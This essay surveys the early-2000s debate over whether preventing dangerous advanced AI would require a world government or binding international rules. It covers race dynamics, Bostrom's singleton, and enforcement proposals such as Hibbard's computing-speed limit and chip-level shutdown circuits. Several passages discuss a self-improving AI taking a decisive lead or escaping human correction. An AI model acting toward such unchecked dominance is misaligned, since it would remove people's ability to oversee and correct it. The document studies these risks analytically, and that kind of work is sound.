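# Would Controlling Advanced AI Require a World Government? The Argument and the Feasibility Objections of the Early 2000s

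## The question and the terms of the early debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do mental work. In the late 1990s a few writers began to expect machines that would do nearly all of that work better than people, and to ask who could stop every state, company and laboratory from building a dangerous one. Some answered that only a world government could, meaning a single government with the power to make laws for all states and enforce them. Others thought that separate states could prevent it by agreement, that governments would not act before a disaster, or that a world authority would itself be dangerous. The debate lasted from about 1997 to 2008 and took place in conference papers, magazine essays and mailing lists, with many participants answering one another.

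### What the writers feared

The early debate concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. Mark Gubrud used the term early, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), for systems that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it and replace a human brain in almost any industrial or military task. Such a machine need not be conscious or resemble a person. Its owner can make as many copies as the hardware allows, without putting each one through twenty years of schooling.

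An AGI could do engineering, so it could work on its own design. Each version would be a better engineer than the last, and the process might continue well past human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, thought this could happen very quickly by human standards, partly because transistors are so much faster than neurons. The fast version was usually called a "hard takeoff". Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that hoped to build a safe AI itself.

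Many of these writers discussed AI together with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. They were most concerned with molecular machines that could copy themselves from the material around them, which nobody had built. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, James Hughes (2007) noted that engineered plagues, robots and molecular replicators might reproduce themselves, unlike guns. He cited an estimate by the nanotechnologist Robert Freitas that runaway replicators could consume the Earth's living matter in about a week, but also Freitas's finding that they would more probably starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough for people to respond. Gubrud saw a closer tie between the two technologies, because a factory that AI runs without human help can already, in principle, build another factory, and AI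 engineers could speed up the development of molecular replicators.

Because an advanced AI might copy and improve itself, participants in the early debate thought that one unsafe project anywhere might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A dangerous car harms the people near it, and everyone else has time to demand a recall. But if a machine reached superintelligence first, with aims that its makers had got wrong, nobody would be left in a position to correct them. Yudkowsky (2003) wrote in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem is people doing it by accident. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) added that people overestimate how well they understand AI and so fail to prepare.

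The number of projects matters because each one adds risk. If each has an independent one percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that *n* projects all end safely is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 90 percent for ten projects and 37 percent for a hundred. Yudkowsky reached a similar view without these figures. He argued that more computing power lowers the skill a team needs to build an AI but not the skill it needs to build a safe one. With enough computing power, crude methods would be enough, and a project that skipped safety would finish ahead of the others. Yudkowsky guessed that in that situation humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

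The argument depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. If AI systems improve gradually, and at about the same rate everywhere, a bad one faces many equally strong rivals and people can learn from the failure. Yudkowsky thought his critic Bill Hibbard was assuming this kind of world. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) expected the dangerous machines to be five-billion-dollar computers, and he expected their corporate and government owners to build in their own values of profit or political and military power. A regulator could find a few dozen such owners, but Yudkowsky expected that a lone hacker would eventually be able to build an AI, and a regulator could hardly find every programmer with a powerful computer at home.

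### Joy's essay and Kurzweil's answer

These worries reached the wider public in April 2000, when the technology magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had presented the argument in a short talk the previous October. Making twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction often required large plants, such as those for processing uranium, or specialized knowledge that few people had. Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, predicted that the powerful technologies of the new century would be small, portable and usable by small groups, and therefore harder to control.

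In *Wired*, Joy applied this to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for what individuals might do with them. Sean Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, an arms-control article sympathetic to Joy, explains the rest of the reasoning, which is that nobody profits from publicizing the dangers, while strong financial incentives and competition drive companies to pursue the technologies. Joy also distrusted technical defenses. K. Eric Drexler, who had popularized the idea of molecular machines, had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of protective nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous ones. Joy replied that such a shield might itself attack the living world, and that shields against robots or engineered organisms would have similar problems. The only option he saw left was relinquishment,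 which meant giving up research into a technology altogether, or in his words "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Gary Stix of *Scientific American* mocked a "morose" Joy for worrying about swarms of nanorobots when chemical and biological weapons already existed. Howard thought this was a parody of Joy's position, since Joy had also feared that nanotechnology would make those weapons worse. Seven years later, Hughes judged that Joy's essay had had little effect on policy, though it had introduced many campaigners to the subject. One group of these campaigners, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

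The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known reply, and he agreed with most of the diagnosis. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) said that he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention and often defended their plausibility against sceptics. He and Joy differed over what he called the "granularity" of relinquishment. Kurzweil argued that abandoning a whole field would mean losing its benefits, such as the human insulin and better AIDS treatments that biotechnology had already delivered. He also argued that nanotechnology could not be shut down at any central point, because it grew out of a trend toward miniaturization across many industries. A ban, he said, would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, including terrorists, and it would be "economic suicide" for any company or nation to give up technological progress.

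That last point is a form of the competitive-pressure argument, the claim that each state or developer must build dangerous AI because a rival will if it does not. Joy saw this pressure as part of the danger, while Kurzweil saw it as a reason broad relinquishment would fail.

Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, under which researchers would give up particular designs but not the whole field. They would not build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment or that carried their own copying instructions. The engineer Ralph Merkle had described a safer design in which each replicator must fetch its instructions from a secure central server. Kurzweil also wanted oversight by regulators, technical defenses and computer-assisted police surveillance. His test case was the computer virus, which also replicates itself. He estimated that the damage from viruses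 was much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses are not lethal by saying that people would respond far more intensely to something that was. The comparison still helps his case less than he supposed, because virus defenses succeed by keeping average losses low while many attacks get through, and the writers on superintelligence feared the first attack to get through.

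Other critics focused on enforcement. The philosopher Max More asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group in the world. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment a utopian fantasy and said that coercion would make it a "frightening dystopia". According to Stanford University's *Suggested Solutions*, a student web project, Kurzweil told a symposium that only a totalitarian system could make people forgo technology in general. Within months of Joy's essay, then, critics had raised the prospect of a controlling authority as an objection to relinquishment. In the magazine exchange *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil and Michael Dertouzos, of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, both rejected relinquishment and accepted some regulatory oversight, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. Dertouzos doubted that anyone could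 forecast technology well enough to know what to give up.

### From self-regulation to world government

Between leaving researchers alone and merging all states lie several arrangements, which differ in who makes the rules and in what happens to a holdout, a state that stays outside an agreement or breaks it in secret. Most of the examples below come from Hughes. From weakest to strongest:

1. Researchers regulate themselves. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, drew up guidelines that asked nanotechnologists not to build machines able to replicate in the wild. A researcher who ignored them broke no law.
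2. A state passes a national law. The United States barred the export of certain encryption software and other systems of military significance. Other states remained free to develop their own. In Resolution 1540 the UN Security Council required every state to keep weapons technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, but each state still had to write and apply its own rules.
3. States sign a treaty without inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no machinery for investigating or punishing a breach. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its weapons program.
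4. States sign a treaty and admit inspectors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency investigates states that it suspects of hiding a weapons program behind nuclear power. Its inspectors depend on other states to apply pressure, and Hughes thought the United Nations had failed to muster enough of it against Iraq, Iran or North Korea.
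5. States create a supranational agency with power to compel. A supranational agency is a body above states that can inspect or compel them in one field while they remain separate. No agency has had full power of this kind over weapons. Hughes found a partial parallel in trade, where agreements on patents and copyright oblige governments to stop violations by their own firms or face sanctions.
6. States come under a world government. None has ever existed. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts at limited forms of one, and noted that each grew out of a world war.

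In international relations, a regime is a set of agreed rules and the bodies that run them, which may or may not have the power to enforce them. Verification is how the parties check that the others are keeping an agreement, and it is part of the nuclear treaty but not the biological one. Political unification is the merging of states under one authority they cannot lawfully defy. It can be complete or limited to security, in which case states keep their own laws on everything else. Gubrud meant something close to this limited form when he called for "a single global regime" in security while warning that a world government could become a tyranny.

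The ladder does not specify what the rules would forbid. Howard, who wanted a treaty for nanotechnology, insisted that its drafters would have to choose between abolishing the technology and regulating it, because the two aims reflect different views of where the danger lies. He expected them to choose regulation because money was already flowing into the field, and he suggested adapting the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans weapons of mass destruction from space but allows peaceful uses.

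Bostrom's term, singleton, covers much more than a world government. It means a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. Bostrom also counted a superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten, and even a moral code so widely adopted and well enforced that it steered the world like a single agent. A singleton may allow a great deal of variety beneath it, as a liberal state does. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies in space were within reach. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. A writer can therefore believe that a safe future needs a singleton without wanting a world government.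 Yudkowsky, for example, expected that a friendly superintelligence might serve as a kind of operating system for the solar system and step in only to prevent harm.

### Three separate questions

Whether anything short of political unification would work depends on how rivals behave and how much inspectors can see. Whether unification, or even ordinary regulation, could be achieved in time depends on politics and the pace of the technology. Whether unification would be good depends on what a world authority would do with its power and whether anyone could remove it. Unification might be the only thing that works and still be impossible to achieve in time. Even if it could be achieved, it might be worse than the danger it was meant to remove.

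The early writers often slid from one of these questions to another. More's complaint that relinquishment was "utopian", for example, concerned whether it could happen, while his complaint about "dystopia" concerned whether anyone should want it enforced. Hughes dismissed relinquishment because states would never adopt it. He then called for powerful supranational agencies, admitted that this might sound just as quixotic, and defended it by arguing that there was no other choice. But needing such agencies does not make them easier to establish. Bostrom separated the questions more clearly, setting out the advantages and disadvantages of a singleton before giving his opinion that one would probably form.

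The main texts of the debate, in order of date:

| Year | Author | Kind of text | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gubrud | Conference paper | Rival states with AGI or self-replicating factories could not keep a stable armed peace |
| 2000 | Joy | Magazine essay in *Wired* | Humanity should relinquish the most dangerous lines of research |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | Book-length online work | Relinquishment is impossible and regulation would misfire; build a safe AI first |
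| 2003 | Hibbard | Mailing-list critique | Democratic governments must regulate AI and monitor its development |
| 2005 | Bostrom | Philosophical note | A singleton could solve coordination problems that separate powers may not |
| 2007 | Hughes | Book chapter | Supranational agencies should verify and enforce rules on dangerous technologies |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Book chapter | People overestimate their understanding of AI and so overlook its risks |

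## The case that only a unified authority could stop the race

In March 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

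Vinge doubted safety rules for the same reason. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favor the more dangerous machine. He hoped people could influence the starting conditions, and he recommended more research on combining human minds with computers, but he did not conclude that the world needed a common authority. Other writers took similar reasoning further and argued that only an authority over all the rivals could end the rivalry.

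### The argument in four premises

Applied to states, the competitive-pressure argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI would give whoever has it first a large military and economic lead.
2. States cannot see enough of each other's work to know whether a rival is holding back.
3. A state that holds back leaves the lead to others, so its restraint rewards them.
4. No power stands above the states that could punish one for breaking a promise to hold back.

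If all four are true, a government does better by building, no matter what it expects its rivals to do. It has to keep up if they build, and it can win if they hold back. So they all build, though each might have preferred that none did. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest of game theorists' formal models of such races. Companies face similar pressure, but a government can ban a product for all of them at once, and no comparable authority exists above states.

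These premises do not yet show that only a unified authority would help. Inspectors might reduce the secrecy, or a group of states might agree to punish any state that cheated. The case for unification depends mainly on the further claim that such remedies would fail whenever a state thought its survival was at stake, as long as each state kept its own forces and could withdraw.

### Einstein and the atomic bomb

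Albert Einstein had made much the same case about the atomic bomb. In a 1945 magazine article, reported in Time's *Einstein on Politics*, he argued that war was inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed. He wanted the United States to entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government, not to the United Nations.

Einstein gave his reasoning more fully in an open letter of October 1947, *To the General Assembly of the United Nations*, which The Mahurangi Magazine has reprinted. Two years after the war, he saw no appreciable progress on controlling atomic energy, despite proposals such as the American Baruch Plan. Because no supranational authority could keep the peace, he wrote, responsible leaders had to assume that war would come, and every precaution they took added to the general fear. As long as governments considered atomic weapons vital to their security, none would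 give "more than lip service" to treaties. He did not think a shared ideology would help much. He expected that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union would have caused similar strains if both had been capitalist or both communist.

Einstein wanted the UN General Assembly to begin the transition to world government. He proposed giving it authority over the Security Council, where the great powers held a veto. Voters would elect its delegates directly, and it would stay in session throughout the transition. If the Soviet Union still refused to join after every sincere effort to include it, he thought the other countries should form a partial world government without it. This government would have to cover at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas and remain open to new members. Einstein thought such a bloc would be strong enough to abandon military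 secrecy. In his version of the argument, secrecy results from the lack of a common authority and would end once one existed.

By 1950, Einstein had doubts about policing. In *Arms Can Bring No Security* (Einstein, 1950), he still favored what he called a "restricted world government", but he now wrote that cooperation rests first on mutual trust and second on courts and police. He also said international control reminded him of Prohibition.

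The arms race that Einstein feared did happen. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), puts the peak at 70,000 warheads in 1986. But the superpowers never fought the war that was supposed to follow, and Bostrom partly credits treaties for the fact that only nine states had nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima. Applying Einstein's conclusion to AI therefore requires explaining why mutual deterrence, which held between nuclear powers, would not hold again.

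### Gubrud on automated arms production

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland's physics department, argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, because no one could expect a meaningful victory in a war between states with hundreds of them. Automated production, he argued, would break this stalemate. Human limits had slowed weapons development during the Cold War, since engineers get tired, make mistakes and go home at night. People also resist being herded into senseless wars. Once AI replaces people, a government can order its factories and weapons into action "without delay or resistance". Factories that need no workers can also build more factories, so output grows exponentially.

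Cold War strategists had distinguished two kinds of stability between armed rivals. An arms race is stable if surging ahead brings little advantage, for example because the other side will match the increase. A crisis is stable if neither side gains much by mobilizing or attacking first. Gubrud thought self-copying production would upset both.

Gubrud supposed that molecular machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes and use up the available matter and energy within hours. If production doubles every *T* minutes, a state that starts *d* minutes late is behind by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*). With fifteen-minute generations, a one-hour delay leaves it outnumbered sixteen to one. The late starter can catch up when both sides run short of materials, but by then the leader may have attacked. He thought that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful first strike,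 so neither side could safely wait to see what the other did. He expected ordinary factories under AI control to copy themselves much more slowly, which would give governments more time to respond, but they would still gain by starting early.

Gubrud expected danger even if both sides started at the same time and ended up equal. Their forces would share the oceans and the space near Earth, and opposing weapons would sit closer together as their numbers grew. An attacker who struck everywhere at once could do great damage before the other side's signals, limited by the speed of light, set off a response. Missile submarines had steadied the Cold War because they were hard to find, but swarms of tiny sensors would find them. Machine-dug shelters and cheap interceptors might also protect a country from nuclear retaliation.

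From this he concluded that "deterrence will become obsolete", although parts of his paper are less certain. He admitted that very large nuclear arsenals ought to deter any attack likely to provoke their use, and that states could prolong nuclear deterrence by building more weapons and hiding them better. His fastest scenario also requires molecular machines that nobody had built. The argument from AI alone follows the same logic but is weaker because its scenario is slower.

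Gubrud doubted that a country could avoid an unstable balance by getting too far ahead for any rival to match. The earlier a country wants the technology, the more steeply the cost rises, so the United States would have to pay a great deal for a lead of a few years, and countries that could not afford a crash program might still be close behind. The winner would have at most those few years to impose an order that kept rivals down. The rivals would still have nuclear weapons, and he did not think that democratic leaders would start a war against a large power that had not provoked them. But governments would still fear that another country might succeed, and Gubrud considered this fear the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

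He was more hopeful about inspection than the argument's second premise would allow. He accepted that critics could easily dismiss a complete ban on molecular machines in weapons manufacture as unverifiable. But he thought states could verify a promise not to mass-produce arms, or prepare the plants for it, by letting their treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory. He worried that states that kept threatening each other would probably withdraw from a weak agreement when a confrontation became serious, which is when they would most need it. He therefore wanted controls in place while nations were at peace, but he noted that the only natural support for arms control is public anxiety about war, and there is little of it in peacetime.

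Gubrud proposed "an integrated international security system". States would give up enough sovereignty to permit intrusive inspection, cooperate militarily and live under common international laws, but would keep their local laws and customs. In *Small Security*, a March 2002 paper for the US National Defense University, Petersen and Egan stressed that Gubrud was arguing "not for a world government" but for a security system. They thought the United States was already building something like it through its coalition against terrorism after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

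This reading fits what Gubrud proposed, but it fits his account of the danger less well. He wrote that separate armed forces under separate command, within reach of each other, are a potential source of war even without ill will between the states. A coalition leaves those separate commands in place, and any member can quit. If Gubrud was right about the cause, his security system would need to control the forces or be able to stop any member from rearming. He did not explain who would hold that power or how states would come to hand it over.

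### Bostrom's singleton and the vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom cited Gubrud's paper in 2005 when he listed four coordination problems that a singleton could solve. The first was dangerous arms races. The second was a race to colonize space, which would use up shared resources, according to a model by Robin Hanson. The third was extreme inequality, which could arise if one state, group or person gained a decisive technology and used it against the rest of humanity. The fourth was evolution, because competition may spread traits that nobody values, and a singleton could change which traits succeed.

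Inequality differs from the other problems on this list because the group that gains the decisive technology may become a singleton itself. Bostrom argued that people who set up a singleton beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. He claimed only that the problems on the list "may be unsolvable" in a world of many independent powers.

Bostrom's 2019 paper gives a more general argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of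 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely enough that a few people are willing to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

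Bostrom used imaginary cases to show how these features could lead to disaster. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A small fraction of people would do it, and an agreement among governments would not stop them unless police could detect and interrupt their preparations. Bostrom described a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

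In a "safe first strike" scenario, whichever state attacks first survives and the other does not. Bostrom named AI among the technologies that might create such a situation. Better domestic policing would help little, because the governments themselves are the danger. His solution is a global institution that bans every state from having the weapon and inspects them all.

Bostrom also adapted a real episode that resembles the AI race more closely. Before the first atomic test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found that it would not. Bostrom asks what the project's leaders would have done if the answer had been a 1 percent chance, and settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. They would surely have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, so they might have gone ahead.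 A leading AI developer could likewise have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody who will take greater risks.

Some dangers would require both stronger policing and stronger global governance. If one person with an engineered germ could kill billions, a state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom thought other states would have grounds for complaint, and that effective global governance would help deal with the reluctant state. This is the hardest case for voluntary agreements, because one holdout is enough to cause the disaster. He saw less promise in other remedies, because stopping all technological development is unrealistic, slowing the most dangerous research mostly buys time, and no program of moral improvement will reach everyone.

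Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true. He also did not judge global governance or surveillance overall, because he had mostly set aside their dangers. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

Another difficulty is that part of Bostrom's conclusion follows from his definitions. He defines global governance as the capacity to solve the gravest coordination problems reliably, so a world that cannot solve them lacks it. Bostrom accepted that this does not show that only a world government could provide that capacity. He thought the institutions would have to prevent great-power wars, arms races and reckless development, but could let states disagree about many other things.

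### By consent or by conquest

In 2005 Bostrom thought support for a singleton could grow gradually as coordination problems became more pressing, or quickly after a catastrophe. States might also come under one authority without agreeing to it, if one agency gained a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology and used it to keep everyone else from catching up. In 2019 he wrote that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" for one superpower to become strong enough to impose safety measures on the rest of the world in an emergency.

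Gubrud thought such a lead unlikely, while Bostrom treated it as a serious possibility. How likely it is depends partly on how long a lead would last. Gubrud pictured a large industrial effort in which competitors close the gap within a few years. In a hard takeoff, where an AI quickly improves itself, a few months might be enough to make the lead permanent. Even so, dominance is a poor plan for ending a race, because the prospect that someone might win gives every rival a reason to hurry, or to attack before the lead becomes permanent. Einstein had considered a similar outcome in another 1947 article, which The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) quotes. He was certain that world government would come in time, but if it came after another world war, the victor would establish it.

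The political scientist Alexander Wendt also expected unification. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, defined a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence and guessed that one would emerge within a hundred years. He did not think fear of weapons would be enough. Nuclear powers can deter each other and may prefer a standoff to giving up sovereignty, and even states that would all be safer under a common power may not trust each other enough to create one. Wendt added a second force, the desire of people and groups for recognition as equals with enforceable rights. As war becomes more destructive and people press for recognition, he expected hostile states first to accept each other's sovereignty, then to settle disputes peacefully, then to defend each other against aggressors, and finally to form a world state. Conquest could create a world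 state sooner, but it would not last unless the conqueror recognized the conquered as equals, since otherwise they would try to break away. The world state could leave national armies and local self-rule in place if it could make binding decisions about violence. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that such a state is not inevitable. If Wendt's guess of a century is roughly right, the process could easily be too slow for the machines that Vinge expected by 2030.

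Wendt's point about trust is a problem for anyone who hopes to unify states by consent, because the distrust that makes a common authority seem necessary also makes it hard to create.

### One government or one enforceable rule

These writers rely on different parts of the argument and ask for different things:

| Author | What the argument relies on most | What the author wanted or expected |
|---|---|---|
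| Vinge, 1993 | The advantage of being first, which somebody will always take | No authority; people can only influence how the change begins |
| Einstein, 1947 | The lack of any power above states | A world government, without the Soviet Union if necessary |
| Gubrud, 1997 | The advantage of arming or striking early | A common security system, with local laws left to states |
| Bostrom, 2005 | The lack of any power above competing groups | A singleton, which need not be a government |
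| Bostrom, 2019 | The lack of reliable enforcement against states and individuals | Preventive policing and global governance of the gravest dangers |
| Wendt, 2003 | Costly war and unequal recognition in a world without a common power | A world state, possibly with national armies |

None of these arguments relies mainly on secrecy. Vinge's would hold even if every state could watch every other, because he thought the advantage of being first was tempting enough by itself. Gubrud expected that inspectors could detect a large military buildup if states let them in. These writers therefore saw verification as only a partial solution, since a state that saw its rival cheating would still need a way to respond.

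Of the five writers, only Einstein explicitly asked for a world government. The premises support something narrower, a rule against building certain machines that binds every state and that no state can abandon in a crisis. Such a rule requires no common policy on taxes, schools or trade, but it does require somebody to decide when a state has broken it and enough force to stop even the strongest state. If one body held both powers, it would be a government in matters of security, even if it were not called one. States could avoid creating such a government only if they could enforce the rule together while keeping their own armies.

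## The case for binding rules among states that stay separate

States already share authority over particular subjects without merging. Most countries that have no nuclear weapons let foreign inspectors into their reactors, and members of the World Trade Organization answer to its panels when they restrict imported food. Several writers on dangerous technology wanted to extend this practice to AI. They agreed that an unenforced promise between rivals would fail, but thought states could give an agency enough power to enforce one set of rules while keeping their own governments, armies and laws on everything else.

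### Hughes's transnational agencies

James Hughes reached his 2007 proposal by ruling out the alternatives. He doubted that states would ever agree to relinquishment, and he had two objections to it even if they did. First, a country that gives up research on a threat also gives up research on defenses against it. A complete ban on work with smallpox or anthrax would stop work on vaccines, and a ban on robotics would leave the states that obeyed it unprepared for those that did not. Second, new technology may help people survive natural threats such as epidemics, floods or asteroid strikes. Hughes suggested that giving it up might be riskier over several decades than developing it.

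He gave self-regulation more credit. Codes of conduct, together with export limits in the leading countries, could delay a technology's spread. But they could not restrain a government that wanted a weapon, and companies had little reason to pay for safety because, as Hughes pointed out, there is no attractive market in preventing a hypothetical apocalypse. The US government's Bioshield program had offered billions of dollars for vaccines against biological weapons and still failed to interest drug companies. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, similarly called AI companies' voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

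Hughes therefore wanted treaties that would set up agencies to inspect laboratories and compel states to comply. The agencies would track dangerous materials, check laboratory records and make sure the staff had been vetted. Every DNA synthesizer, a machine that builds genes to order, would carry an electronic locator and appear on an international register, as the biologist George Church had proposed. Satellites would scan for heat from runaway nanomachines. Intelligence analysts would read scientific journals to find risky research and the people doing it. In some fields, national and transnational authorities would review papers before publication and remove the dangerous parts.

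AI was the hardest case. A bomb program needs large plants, but Hughes thought the idea of an AI "facility" was "completely irrelevant", because surveillance would have to cover the whole global information network. He proposed linking the groups that fight computer viruses with police and cyberwarfare agencies, and having them watch for "self-willed information architectures". He was wrong about facilities, at least for the systems of the 2020s. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which makes developers easier to find than he expected, although a finished model is a file that people can copy.

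If a state broke the rules, penalties would rise from economic sanctions to military force. Hughes wrote of "triggers" for enforcement, which suggests that a finding of guilt would lead to penalties without new bargaining. He did not explain who would command the troops or whether a great power could veto their use. He knew the precedents were poor. He cited the Genocide Convention as an example of the world law he had in mind, then conceded that Sudan had obstructed both investigators and peacekeepers in Darfur while the UN failed to mobilize force. UN members had also shown little interest in creating a supranational force to enforce world law.

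Hughes expected open societies to do part of the inspecting. He argued that the main threats come from secret military programs and from groups hidden in closed states. In a democracy, trade unions and campaign groups can investigate a laboratory and raise the alarm, but people under authoritarian rule cannot even organize in response to a suspicious pattern of disease. He therefore called open and democratic societies a precondition for effective control.

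That condition is demanding because the states that most need inspection are the least likely to meet it, and Hughes offered no way to open them up. This is a particular problem for AI because two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026), and one of the two leaders in AI is China.

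### When an agency becomes a government

An agency with the power to search laboratories and order military action might already amount to political unification in security matters, depending on whether a state can lawfully defy it. A state can escape International Atomic Energy Agency inspections by leaving the treaty that requires them, as North Korea did. The UN Security Council is closer to a government because its decisions bind every UN member and it can authorize force, but each of its five permanent members can veto any action against itself.

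Hughes's agencies would be more than a regime among separate states if their findings automatically triggered sanctions and force against any state, and if no state could leave. If governments voted on each use of force and supplied the soldiers, the agencies would remain part of a regime, and a strong state could probably ignore them. Hughes seems to have wanted the stronger powers while describing the result as regulation. With those powers, his plan would be a partial unification covering a few technologies. A state would lose the final say over some of its laboratories and over when others could attack it.

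The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that there is a stable form of order between anarchy and hierarchy. He thought both threaten people's security, because anarchy leaves their neighbors unrestrained and hierarchy does the same for their ruler. He called the order between them "negarchy", in which the members restrain each other and any central body they create. His main example was the United States from 1787 to 1861, when the states kept their own militias and the federal government had a small army. He thought nuclear weapons had made a similar arrangement necessary for the whole planet, with states binding one another through arms control and no world state holding all the weapons.

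Under such an order for AI, each major state would keep some means of stopping the others from building a forbidden machine, and no central body could build one either. Deudney's example, the American union, also shows how such an order can fail, since eleven states tried to leave it and only a war settled whether they could.

### Hibbard's limit on computing speed

Bill Hibbard started from national law. Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would make a good outcome more likely. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied with a draft. It covered any machine that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second. The only initial goal such a machine could have was human happiness, which it would measure with software trained to recognize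 happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard wanted *N* to be low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person, and guessed that it should be about 10^15. People could apply for exemptions for learning machines with harmless uses if they accepted inspection.

He described two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit, much as only the government may build nuclear weapons. Competing teams could work inside the project, and the US national academies of science and engineering would oversee reviews of their designs. The project's huge budget would draw talented designers away from illegal work. Under the looser version, private projects could also get licenses, but inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that they complied.

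To find illegal projects, Hibbard would look for their computers and their experts. He noted that chip factories are much less common than chips, so manufacturers could build a circuit into every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N*. The circuit would detect when many such chips were working together on one tightly connected problem and shut them down unless they had an inspection certificate. Or the law could restrict sales of powerful chips to certified data centers. Police would also recruit informers, since many people would know about a project that large and some of them would quarrel.

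Hibbard's two-sentence international plan called for treaties that would prohibit the military use of learning machines above the limit and create bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate regulation and inspection. States would give up little sovereignty, but the race between them might continue, because each could have its own government AI project and a machine that can do general engineering is hard to certify as civilian. Hibbard relied on voters to hold the government project accountable. In his earlier critique, he had argued that only a strong public movement could force governments and corporations to build machines that served everyone, but this remedy is available only where governments answer to the public.

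The enforcement plan resembles what later writers call compute thresholds, legal limits based on the computing power used to train an AI system. Modern proposals also involve exempting narrow uses, concentrating chips in inspected data centers and looking for ways to monitor them from inside. The main difference is that Hibbard limited a machine's speed, while modern thresholds are usually based on the total operations in a training run. A computer running at 10^15 operations per second would need about four months to perform 10^22 operations and 32 years to perform 10^24. Both totals matter in the treaty draft described below.

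Hibbard's limit is out of date. In 2003 he expected machine intelligence to appear first in facilities like a Japanese supercomputer center that ran at 4 × 10^13 operations per second, one twenty-fifth of his limit. Nvidia's H100 AI chip, which costs about $30,000, now performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly his limit. An ordinary home computer exceeds his separate limit for individual chips by a factor of about 100.

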